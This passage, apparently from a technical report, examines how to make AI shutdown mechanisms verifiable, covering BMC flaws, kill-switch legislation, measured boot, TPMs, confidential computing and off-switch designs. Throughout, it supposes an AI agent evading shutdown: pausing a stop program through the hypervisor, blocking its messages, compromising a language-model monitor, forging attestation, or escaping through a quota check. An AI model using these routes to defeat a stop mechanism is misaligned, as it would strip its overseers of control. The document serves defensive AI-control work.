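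Attackers have already exploited one of these weaknesses. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in AMI's BMC software that let attackers bypass the login. Millions of devices contain AMI's BMCs, including some from Dell, Lenovo and NVIDIA. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. That June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, apparently the first BMC flaw to appear there, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

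NVIDIA's security researchers looked for such flaws in BMC firmware that is common in data-centre servers, working from the finished software without its source code. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits to judge how serious the flaws were. The work also gave NVIDIA a way to check its own products and test the patches. It suggests that makers can't rely on keeping their source code secret, particularly now that AI models do this kind of analysis well.

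Two other flaws undermine the checks meant to keep altered firmware out. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (January 2026) describes a weakness, found by researchers at the security firm Binarly, in how some Supermicro BMCs verify signatures. An attacker could use it to install a specially crafted firmware image. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11488* (2020) describes an older flaw in NVIDIA's DGX-1 and DGX-2 servers, whose BMC firmware checked signatures with a public key it had not validated. Versions released before the fix could have accepted firmware that NVIDIA never signed.

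Supermicro's severity score reflects the high privileges an attacker needs before exploiting the flaw. This requirement makes the flaw less urgent for most customers, but an insider-level adversary may already have those privileges. An operator who ranks repairs by published scores will therefore tend to underrate the flaws that matter most for a shutdown mechanism.

A server may also have more than one management controller. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a vulnerability in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, which are built for large AI workloads. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could also gain administrator access to a second controller, the HGX Management Controller. The attacker could then run code, tamper with data or put the system out of service. An operator who lists only the BMC would miss a component that needs its own measurement and updates.

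*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated that a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning while going undetected by traditional security controls. A CNN story on what appears to be the same research, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), describes chatbots giving users faulty and dangerous answers.

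Faulty answers matter for shutdown because many monitors are language models. If a compromise of this kind reached the machine that runs the monitor, the monitor might approve work it should have flagged, and no stop command would be given. Eclypsium gains customers when people worry about such compromises, so there is reason for some caution about what it emphasizes. NVIDIA's involvement makes the finding more credible, since the company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in AI servers. Still, the demonstration doesn't show how often attackers do this in practice.

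The operator should treat the BMC as part of the shutdown path even if no stop command normally passes through it. Its firmware should be measured from the moment the server powers on, and no AI agent should hold its passwords. The BMC is also a poor choice as the only fallback because it depends on its firmware being intact, whereas a breaker that a person can reach does not.

### What the law asks for

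No US federal law yet requires AI companies to keep an off-switch, but the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web.

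The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others AI systems that each took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system's inference, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The bill lists stopping inference separately from shutting down, so a company that could only block output might not satisfy it. After certain serious incidents, the homeland security secretary could order a company to take any of these steps.

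The text does not require a company to prove that its shutdown mechanism is unaltered. The closest requirement is to report incidents, including an AI system subverting a shutdown mechanism or hiding its actions from one, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. But a company that never checks its stop code may never become aware of tampering. The word "maintain" suggests that the company would be in breach as soon as the mechanism stopped working, though the company and the government might not find out until an order failed.

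Other clauses allow for attestation without requiring it. After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the government must verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Attestation reports could be part of that evidence, although by then the government would be checking whether the system stopped. The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which is a reason not to cut the power first if a gentler method works. The secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, and those seem the most natural place to recommend attesting the stop code.

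The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. However, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to look for faults, because they aren't fined for those they fix promptly. But the 30-day allowance also gives them less reason to pay for evidence that would reveal a fault on the day it appears.

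Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so a powerful model in a company's research cluster doesn't fall under Article 14 merely because it is powerful.

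Like the American bill, Article 14 requires the ability to stop a system but not proof that the stop mechanism is intact. Article 15 comes closer, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That wording fits an outside hacker better than an AI agent misusing access that its own company gave it. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

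## Measuring the code from power-on

In measured boot, the chain of measurements begins with the first instruction the machine runs and continues up to the stop program. Each piece of code hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control. On a typical server, the chain could run like this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the maker built permanently into the hardware. This code hashes the firmware and records the result.
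2. The firmware sets up the memory and devices, then hashes the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the files it needs first.
4. The operating system hashes the stop program and its settings file, then starts the program.

An intruder who replaces the boot loader can make it record a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the replacement boot loader's hash. Only the permanent code in step 1, the root of trust, runs without being measured.

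The chain of measurements must also extend to the stop program. *Why PureBoot is superior security* (2026), a post on the forum of the computer maker Purism, describes an attack that the security firm AmberWolf presented that August on HP's ThinPro 8 and 9. These systems encrypt the disk and are supposed to release the key only after an approved start-up. According to a news digest by zkSecurity, the measurements left out the kernel and its first files, so a thief could alter the start-up and still get the key. A verifier would have seen only approved values. Similarly, if an operator's chain ends at step 3, the stop program is not measured and could be altered without the verifier detecting it.

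Google uses a stricter arrangement on its own servers. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a security chip that sits between a processor and the storage holding its firmware. At power-on, Titan tests its own memory, checks the signature on its own firmware, and then checks every byte of the processor's firmware before letting the processor start. This combines secure boot with measurement and lets Google identify what the machine ran from the first instruction. Titan can do the same for a BMC or an AI accelerator.

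### How a TPM records measurements

The measurements have to go somewhere that later code can't erase them. On most PCs and many servers, they go to a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security component with its own keys and a set of small memory locations called registers. Software can't simply write a value into one of the registers that record start-up. It can only *extend* the register:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ∥ *m*)

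Here *m* is the measurement, *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end. These registers return to zero only when the TPM resets (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, *faulTPM*, 2023).

Real registers commonly hold 256 bits, so a toy hash makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each update appends a measurement to the register's old value, squares the resulting number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. In this example, the approved firmware has the measurement 4, the boot loader 7 and the stop program 2. The register starts at 0, and the firmware's measurement changes it to 4² = 16. Appending the boot loader's 7 gives 167, and 167² leaves a remainder of 970. Appending the stop program's 2 gives 9702, and 9702² leaves 40, which is the value the verifier expects.

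| What loaded | Measurements, in order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code | 4, 7, 2 | 16 | 970 | 40 |
| Altered boot loader | 4, 8, 2 | 16 | 308 | 305 |
| Approved code, last two stages swapped | 4, 2, 7 | 16 | 322 | 861 |

Changing the boot loader changes the final value even if the stop program is the approved one. The final value also depends on the order in which programs load, which is useful because a program that loads early can interfere with those that load later.

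An intruder who altered the boot loader would want the register to read 40 again, but the only way to get there from 305 is to record another measurement that produces 40. With the toy hash, the intruder could try three-digit numbers and soon find that 350 works. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so the same search would be hopeless.

All this assumes that the TPM resets only when the whole machine does. *TPM GPIO fail* describes Intel machines on which software alone could clear the registers because the firmware had left a setting unlocked. Chromium warned that a reset bug made Chrome OS devices' remote statements about their boot mode untrustworthy. A signed TPM report includes a count of resets, so a verifier that tracks restarts might notice an extra reset even if the register values looked correct.

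A wrong final value doesn't show which stage changed, so TPMs have separate registers for different parts of the start-up. *TPM is not the holy way* (2022) lists register 0 for the start-up firmware, 4 for the boot loader and 8 to 15 for the operating system. The firmware also keeps an *event log* of the individual measurements. The verifier runs the logged measurements through the extension rule and compares the results with the signed register values. Editing the log would break the match, so the log doesn't need separate protection.

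Innocent mistakes can also break the match. mjg59 explains in *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* that some Intel machines take a measurement before the firmware runs, and the firmware recalculates it later for the log. If the firmware gets the calculation wrong, a machine that nobody has tampered with fails the check. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause AI hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large clusters need almost every component working. An operator who sees false failures every week will be tempted to loosen the rules, which would make it easier for an intruder's changes to pass.

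### Choosing a root of trust

A server can keep its measurements and keys in several kinds of hardware, and each requires the operator to trust something different.

| Root of trust | What it is | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | A separate chip on the circuit board | The chip, the first code to run, and the wires between the chip and the processor |
| Firmware TPM | A program in a protected part of the processor or its chipset | That protected part, everything running in it, and the first code to run |
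| DICE | A method that needs a secret and some permanent code in a chip | That nobody else has the secret, and that the code hides it in time |
| Caliptra | A block of circuitry inside a larger chip | The block, its factory secret and, in one mode, the measurements that the rest of the chip supplies |
| OpenTitan | A security chip with a published design | That the manufacturer built what the design specifies |

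A discrete TPM is somewhat resistant to tampering, but its wires are exposed. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* showed that a device attached to these wires could fake the recorded measurements. The verifier would then receive a genuine signature over false values. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance*, a May 2026 draft, lists suppressing, injecting and redirecting measurements among the threats.

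A firmware TPM avoids those wires but depends on a more complicated processor. Cloud customers may get a third kind, a virtual TPM. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) point out in *TPM-FAIL* that this is software that runs within the hypervisor's trust boundary. It can protect against an intruder in the customer's operating system, but it is a poor choice for a shutdown path if the threat model includes an adversary who controls the hypervisor, because that adversary could change the registers directly.

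DICE, the *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, builds the measurement into the device's keys. Each chip holds a secret, *s*₀. At power-on, permanent code combines the secret with a hash of the first program, *c*₁, using a one-way function *F*, then hides *s*₀ until the next start. The first program does the same for the second:

*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, *H*(*c*₁)), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, *H*(*c*₂))

Each program derives its signing key from the value it receives. An altered *c*₁ gets a different *s*₁, so it can't produce the approved version's key. Each stage also signs a certificate that gives the next stage's key and measurement, and the verifier can follow these certificates back to the chip maker. If a bug leaks one stage's key, fixing that stage's code automatically gives it a new key, but this doesn't help if the attacker has *s*₀.

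CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open design that puts DICE inside processors, AI accelerators, network cards and other data-centre chips. Microsoft says it established the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design that October. Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. In its "passive" mode, the rest of the chip measures each piece of firmware and stores the measurement in Caliptra before running that firmware. If the chip sends more than eight measurements to be stored before Caliptra's own firmware is running, attestation must stay off until the next full restart.

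In passive mode, the rest of the chip could send Caliptra false measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists this in its table of threats but leaves the mitigation blank. In the newer "subsystem" mode, Caliptra checks and measures the main firmware itself, which seems better for a shutdown path. Neither mode's threat model covers attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

Caliptra offers some protection against a dishonest supplier. A buyer can program a second secret into the chip on delivery, and the device's later keys then depend on both that secret and the factory one. Someone who copied the factory secret beforehand can't derive those keys if the buyer registers the new identity securely. This wouldn't help if the maker had put a back door into the circuitry. Caliptra also includes the chip's debugging state in its identity, so a verifier can tell if an insider restarted a chip with its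 debugging features unlocked.

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that grew out of Google's work on Titan. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported in March that chips made by Nuvoton were shipping in Chromebooks, and that Google expected to deploy them in its data centres later in the year. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's parts. Anyone can review the OpenTitan design, but a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip follows it.

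Laboratory testing of the finished chip fills part of that gap. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering and production chips, including attempts to extract keys and to disrupt the chip with lasers. The laboratory worked with Google and published its test tools so others could repeat the tests. Its public account is favourable but lists no specific weaknesses or success rates, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the chip resisted the attacks.

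### Firmware outside the main processor

The chain described above doesn't cover accelerators, network cards or BMCs, which have their own processors and start-up code. The measurements for a server's main processor can therefore all match their expected values while one of the server's AI accelerators runs altered firmware.

Many newer devices use a standard called the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM) for this. One component requests another's certificate and signed measurements, much as a verifier does over a network. The Trusted Computing Group notes that new accelerators support SPDM, which can also set up an encrypted connection that bypasses the host's operating system. Caliptra can sign a device's responses.

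These answers usually rely on an identity that the device maker issued at the factory. At an industry summit in October 2026, engineers from Google and AMD presented a way for data-centre operators and their tenants to add their own identity certificates over SPDM, as CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced. This would let an AI company check that an accelerator is both a genuine product and one the company installed.

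To verify a shutdown path, the operator needs a report from each device that could block or undo a stop. A server with a main processor, eight accelerators, two network cards and a BMC would produce at least twelve sets of measurements. Each set needs its own reference values, and each firmware update changes some of them.

### When the root of trust fails

A TPM is supposed to keep its keys secret even from an administrator, but in November 2019 Moghimi and colleagues showed that keys could be extracted on some machines. Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics took slightly different times to sign different messages, and an attacker could use the differences to recover a private signing key. With administrator rights, this took about 4 minutes on the Intel TPM and 80 minutes on the STMicroelectronics chip. From an ordinary user account, it took 18 minutes on the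 Intel TPM. The team also recovered a key from a server over a local network in about five hours.

The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a certification that covers timing attacks. Intel released a firmware update nine months after the team reported the problem, and STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected version that resisted the attack. A verifier couldn't have noticed a forgery, because a report signed with a stolen key is valid. Afterwards, the verifier could reject the affected models until the operator had repaired them and replaced their keys.

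In April 2023, Jacob and colleagues published an attack that requires physical access to the machine. They extracted the whole state of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply, using equipment that cost less than $200. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new machine. They used the extracted state to decrypt disks, but an attacker could also take the TPM's attestation keys from it. Existing processors can't be repaired, because any real fix requires changing the hardware or its permanent code.

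The machines in those tests had consumer Ryzen processors, and discrete TPMs are more common in higher-end equipment, so many AI servers may not have this weakness. On servers that do, the forged reports would look genuine. An unexplained outage of a few hours might reveal the attack, but only if it happened after delivery. The chip's secret never changes, so someone in the supply chain could extract it before the machine reached the buyer.

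PKfail, which became public in July 2024, was a failure of secure boot. Each computer's firmware contains a *Platform Key*, which controls the other keys that secure boot accepts. The firmware company AMI supplied computer makers with test keys, and several makers shipped products that still contained them. Binarly noticed a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" and then found that the private half of one such key had leaked in 2023 (Binarly, 2025). Anyone with that half could approve malicious start-up code. Binarly (2024) counted hundreds of affected device models and warned that an attacker could exploit the flaw from the operating system, without physical access to the machine.

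*PKfail* (2024), a conference talk on the discovery, reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images people uploaded to a checking service, about 8 per cent, contained an untrusted key. Worried owners probably uploaded more than their share, so the rate among all computers may be lower. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists Fujitsu's data-centre servers as affected. The fix was a firmware update or a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key.

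A verifier could have detected this problem, because measured boot normally records the Platform Key along with the other secure boot settings. It would also have recorded the hash of any malicious boot loader, even one whose signature secure boot accepted. But if the operator had copied the reference values from a new machine that already contained the test key, the verifier would have treated the key as approved. CERT/CC adds that many firmware systems had no means of checking their keys remotely, and that no software acted on the warning in the key's name.

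The most recent case affects the code from which many TPMs derive. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two flaws that Intel researchers found, which became public on 11 August. Exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the TPM, which an administrator usually has. The flaws affected AMD and Intel products. A day later, the notice still listed the status of 31 of 37 organisations as unknown, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

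One of the flaws undermines the step in which a certificate service confirms that an attestation key is really inside a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that an attacker could get a false key confirmed and then use that key to forge reports of the registers. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore make a server with an altered stop program look untouched. The other flaw is a timing leak that affects RSA, an older type of key, and can also lead to forged reports under some conditions.

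Makers have issued firmware updates, but certificate services can protect themselves without waiting for them. They can use a check from the Trusted Computing Group that distinguishes a key inside the TPM from one outside it, even if the TPM still has the flaw. A service that wasn't already running this check would not have noticed a false key before August. An operator should repeat the confirmation for existing attestation keys because any of them could be false. For the timing leak, the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends moving away from RSA or setting a strict time limit for answers, so that an attacker can't collect enough timings.

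Updating the TPMs themselves takes longer because it usually requires work from both the TPM maker and the computer maker. Some TPMs also let an administrator reinstall the old, flawed version, so the Trusted Computing Group advises checking TPMs as often as practical instead of trusting them forever after one update. Newer TPMs can help by tying a key to the TPM's own firmware, much as DICE does, so that a repaired TPM has a key that the flawed version never held. Google Cloud says its latest Titan chips have this feature.

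### After the last measurement

A boot measurement covers only what the server loaded at start-up. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's processor then sits idle until another part of the chip sends it a request. If an intruder later uses a bug in the running stop program to alter it in memory, the register in the earlier example still holds 40, and the next report will pass.

Checking a running system requires other tools, but restarting it removes some of the uncertainty. A restart clears changes that exist only in memory. To make a change survive, an intruder has to write it to the disk or firmware, where the next start-up can measure it. Restarting thousands of AI accelerators would interrupt a lot of work, but the control service that issues stop commands probably runs on far fewer machines. If it has a spare, the operator can restart them one at a time every night.

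## Choosing where the stop code runs

A measurement records which stop program a server loaded. Where the program runs determines who can change it afterwards and who can keep it from running. The operator can run it as an ordinary program on the AI system's server, in an enclave, in a confidential virtual machine, on a GPU (the chip that does most AI work) in confidential mode, or on a separate controller. The last column of the table uses the ladder of access from the threat model.

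| Place | What its report contains | Who must be trusted | Access it should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Start-up measurements, if the chain reaches that far | Everyone who can administer the server, and the makers of its hardware and software | Code in a sandbox |
| Intel SGX enclave | A hash of the enclave's starting code and data, and the processor's patch level | Intel and the enclave's developers | Administrator rights, and control of the hypervisor and firmware |
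| Confidential virtual machine | A hash of the machine's starting memory, and the processor's firmware version and settings | Intel or AMD, and the suppliers of everything inside the virtual machine | The same |
| GPU in confidential mode | Hashes of the GPU's firmware and configuration | NVIDIA, and everyone trusted for the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU | The same |
| Separate controller | Measurements of its own firmware, if it has a root of trust | Its maker, and anyone who can log in to it | The same, if the server can't change the controller |

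None of these places helps against an adversary who controls the build process or the chip maker.

### How each place isolates code

On an ordinary server, the operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory, but an administrator can override this protection. A stop program that relies on it is safe only from an agent that stays in its sandbox.

Intel SGX lets an application put part of itself in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents whenever they leave the chip. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explains that Intel's development tools make the programmer list every call that may cross the enclave's boundary. An auditor can start from that list, which makes SGX attractive for a short stop program.

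However, an enclave relies on the operating system and the unprotected part of the application to read files and send messages. It could hold the key that signs stop commands and control when that key is used, but ordinary software would have to send each command from the machine. Enclaves also suit small programs better than large ones. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, enclaves perform poorly on memory-intensive work and lack support for GPUs.

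A confidential virtual machine includes its own operating system, so developers can use existing software unchanged. AMD's SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own memory key, encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over, and uses a hardware table to track which virtual machine owns each page of memory. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes a different arrangement, in which a module signed by Intel manages the protected virtual machines on the hypervisor's behalf. Under both systems, the hypervisor controls when the virtual machine runs, but it can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form and can't change it undetected.

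A whole virtual machine is convenient but harder to audit, because it typically contains Linux, many ordinary programs and third-party code. Kisand and Randmets also point out that no standard file lists all the messages it can exchange with the outside world. Its attestation report covers the memory that the host handed over at the start. The host can add more memory later without changing the hash, so the starting code has to check everything it loads afterwards. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider let customers verify this whole chain for a confidential virtual machine, partly because the provider supplied some of the earliest code. An operator with its own servers can avoid that problem.

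ANSSI concludes that confidential computing can't yet protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack, and recommends dedicated hardware for users who fear such an attack. That advice helps a company that distrusts its cloud provider, but is less useful to an AI company whose adversary is already an administrator on its own machines. Researchers have repeatedly broken confidential computing protections, so the last column of the table describes what the makers intended.

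Of the attacks a TEE might be meant to resist, hardware makers' intentions are least clear for physical ones. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, expects a TEE to resist simple physical attacks, such as attaching a device that monitors memory traffic, but ANSSI says that hardware makers treat all physical attacks as out of scope. An operator shouldn't rely on a TEE to stop an attacker with physical access to the server.

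### GPUs and separate controllers

A stop program doesn't need a GPU, but a monitor that is a language model usually does. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. In this mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. The hardware also encrypts data traveling between the processor and the GPU.

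Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested the firewall on an H100 GPU by trying to read about 4.2 million register locations from the host. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 per cent with confidential mode off to 0.02 per cent with it on. NVIDIA had not documented the purpose of the 1,042 locations that remained readable, and the team asked the company to explain them.

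The GPU's report contains 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, which the verifier compares with values that NVIDIA publishes. The report doesn't identify the AI model, so evidence about the model has to come from the confidential virtual machine that loads it. Protection also depends on the chip's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation encrypts both.

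On that newer generation, the performance loss can be small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same AI workloads with the protections on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. The protections reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent when serving a well-configured model, by 10 to 13 per cent in training, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard, unadapted software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in reporting a small loss, but they publish the settings behind each result and say that NVIDIA found much the same.

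A separate controller has its own processor and memory, and the server can reach it only through the connections the operator installs. The baseboard management controller is the usual example, but NVIDIA assumes in its threat model for confidential GPUs that an adversary may already be able to use it. A device that can only cut the power would be safer because its firmware could be short enough to review completely. If it contained a root of trust such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, it could also attest that firmware.

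### A host can refuse to run intact code

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by how well it keeps data secret and protects data and code from changes, not by whether the code runs. It lists availability attacks, which try to stop a system from working, among the threats that current TEEs do not address.

Intel leaves denial-of-service attacks by the host out of its threat model for TDX because the hypervisor controls all of the virtual machine's resources. *SEV-SNP*, by the AMD engineer Singh, gives much the same reason for AMD's system. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host can pause or destroy a protected virtual machine at any time, or deny it processor time, memory or network access.

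Suppose an AI agent has gained administrator rights on a server where the stop program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The agent can't edit the stop program, but it may be able to make the hypervisor pause it. An attestation report that the operator collected a minute earlier would still have a valid signature and the right measurement. The operator's only sign of a problem would be that the paused program doesn't answer a new request.

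The agent might also leave the stop program running but block its messages, which have to pass through the host to reach the network. Encryption lets the receiver detect altered messages, but it doesn't help if they never arrive. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a host can also supply a false time, so a stop program set to act at noon could run past noon without acting.

A cloud provider must be able to terminate a customer's virtual machine, because otherwise it might be unable to reclaim the server. *Threat Model*, by the confidential computing vendor enclaive, presents the hypervisor's ability to do this at any time as a benefit of SEV-SNP. An operator who runs the AI system in the virtual machine can use this ability to stop the system. But if the stop program runs there, an adversary who controls the hypervisor can switch the program off.

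### Stop code and permission code

Because of this limit, where the code should run depends on what it does. *Stop code* stops the AI system by taking an action, such as sending a command to the scheduler, so the system keeps running if the host pauses the code. *Permission code*, as in OpenAI's Control Room, has to act before the AI system can continue, so pausing it stops the system. To keep the system running, the adversary would have to forge an approval or remove the check that requires one, and a TEE is designed to prevent both.

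If a permission service worked 99.9 per cent of the time, its failures would still interrupt the AI for almost nine hours a year. Operators can run several copies of the service to reduce this downtime, but then each copy needs protection, because an adversary may need to corrupt only one to get an approval.

The check for permission also has to run somewhere that the adversary can't edit. In an ordinary inference engine, an administrator could delete the check and run the model without approval. A better arrangement is to encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and put the inference engine in a confidential virtual machine. A key service then releases the decryption key only if the virtual machine's report shows that the engine includes the check, so an engine with the check removed can't decrypt the weights.

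This works only if the adversary has no unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. Some proposals would build the check into the chips themselves, so that even a stolen model would need permission to run on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that would do this.

### When the AI runs inside the TEE

Putting the inference engine in a TEE protects the permission check, but it also hides the AI system from the people responsible for it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023) describes the aim as leaking no information about the program or its data to the host. If the AI company runs the host, this information is also hidden from its own security staff.

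They would lose several ordinary tools. If they read the virtual machine's memory from the host, they would see only encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in confidential mode because the profiler could leak protected memory. ANSSI says that users who keep the provider's management software out of a virtual machine may lose remote administration features. An electricity meter would still work, since confidential mode barely changed the GPUs' energy use.

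The operator could still stop the system by having the hypervisor terminate the virtual machine. But that would destroy the evidence in the machine's memory, which is encrypted with a temporary key that exists only in the processor. After an incident like the one in July 2026, investigators would depend on whatever logs the virtual machine had already sent out.

A TEE doesn't protect the programs inside it from one another, so putting the monitor in the same TEE as the agent wouldn't secure it. If the agent gained administrator rights within the virtual machine, it could alter the monitor, and the TEE would hide the tampering from the host.

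Separate confidential virtual machines for the agent and the monitor would solve this, though the monitor would see only what the agent's virtual machine sent it. With SEV-SNP, both could instead run in one virtual machine. AMD's *SEV SNP Confidential Guest Services with SVSM* (2022) describes four privilege levels inside a virtual machine, where code at a higher level can deny lower levels access to its memory. AMD uses the top level for services such as a virtual TPM. The monitor could run at that level and the agent at a lower one, and the launch measurement could cover the monitor's code.

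With that arrangement, a host that paused the whole virtual machine would stop both the agent and its monitor. But the hypervisor also schedules the individual virtual processors, so it might be able to run the agent while giving the monitor no processor time. The agent should therefore need regular approval from the monitor to keep running.

### An off-switch built in an enclave

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the start-up Mithril Security built a small working version of permission code. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" who owns a powerful model and a "borrower" who wants to run it on their own computers. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, measure how much the borrower uses the model, and have a "non-removable off-switch".

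Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the prototype, AIGovTool, works:

1. The borrower starts an Intel SGX enclave that contains the serving code but no model.
2. The enclave sends an attestation report to the custodian's server, which checks that the enclave is genuine and has loaded the right code.
3. The custodian's server sends the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
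4. Before each use of the model, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some of their quota left.
5. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down its own server. The enclave then refuses every request.

The borrower owns the host and can pause the enclave or cut its network connection, but doing either would only stop the model. Removing the check would change the enclave's measurement, and the custodian wouldn't send the model to the altered version. The off-switch is "non-removable" in this sense, as long as SGX's security isn't broken.

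One detail of the fourth step is unclear. Elsewhere, Mithril Security says the enclave checks the quota itself and contacts the custodian only when the user's quota runs out. If so, a borrower who lost contact with the custodian could use up the remaining quota before the model stopped. A powerful model with a large quota could do a lot of work before then.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, on an Intel processor without a GPU. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the prototype isn't necessarily deployable, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. Security researchers Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi had earlier audited BlindAI, the software the prototype is based on. They found seven minor weaknesses and one low-severity vulnerability, which could let an attacker overload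 the server by sending it too many models. The audit is reassuring about BlindAI as it was then, but Mithril Security added the off-switch later and no longer maintains BlindAI.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could use such a system to lease advanced models to its allies. The prototype supports the basic mechanism, but not its use at that scale or against a government with physical control of the servers. Its design also treats only the borrower as an adversary, but an AI agent running in the enclave, unlike an image classifier, might try to escape by looking for a flaw in the code that checks its quota.

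### Guillotine, a design for a hostile AI

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that the AI itself is trying to escape. The workshop paper proposes a new kind of hypervisor and the hardware to support it. It reports no prototype, so what follows describes a design.

A TEE hides the protected program from the host. Guillotine instead makes the AI completely visible to its overseers while hiding the overseers from the AI. On each machine, the AI model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or power them down, but the model's cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory. To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model must place a request in a shared area, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.

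This design would address the availability problem for an adversary confined to the model's cores. The model can't take processor time from the hypervisor because they never share a core, and the hardware limits how often the model can interrupt the hypervisor with requests.

A control console connects to the hypervisor's cores over dedicated wires. Before loading a model, the console uses attestation to check that the machine contains genuine Guillotine hardware and an approved hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want people to inspect the hardware regularly for tampering and for new equipment that a model might have persuaded a technician to install.

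The console can place a model at one of six levels of isolation. It can let the model run normally, restrict its inputs and outputs, or cut it off from all devices while leaving it in memory for study. At the stricter levels, it can power down the machine and disconnect the cables, damage the cables so that someone has to replace them, or destroy the equipment by fire, flooding or other means. The console and the hypervisor regularly exchange signals called heartbeats. If either stops receiving the other's heartbeats, the machine powers down and disconnects, so a loss of signal stops the AI, as it does with permission code.

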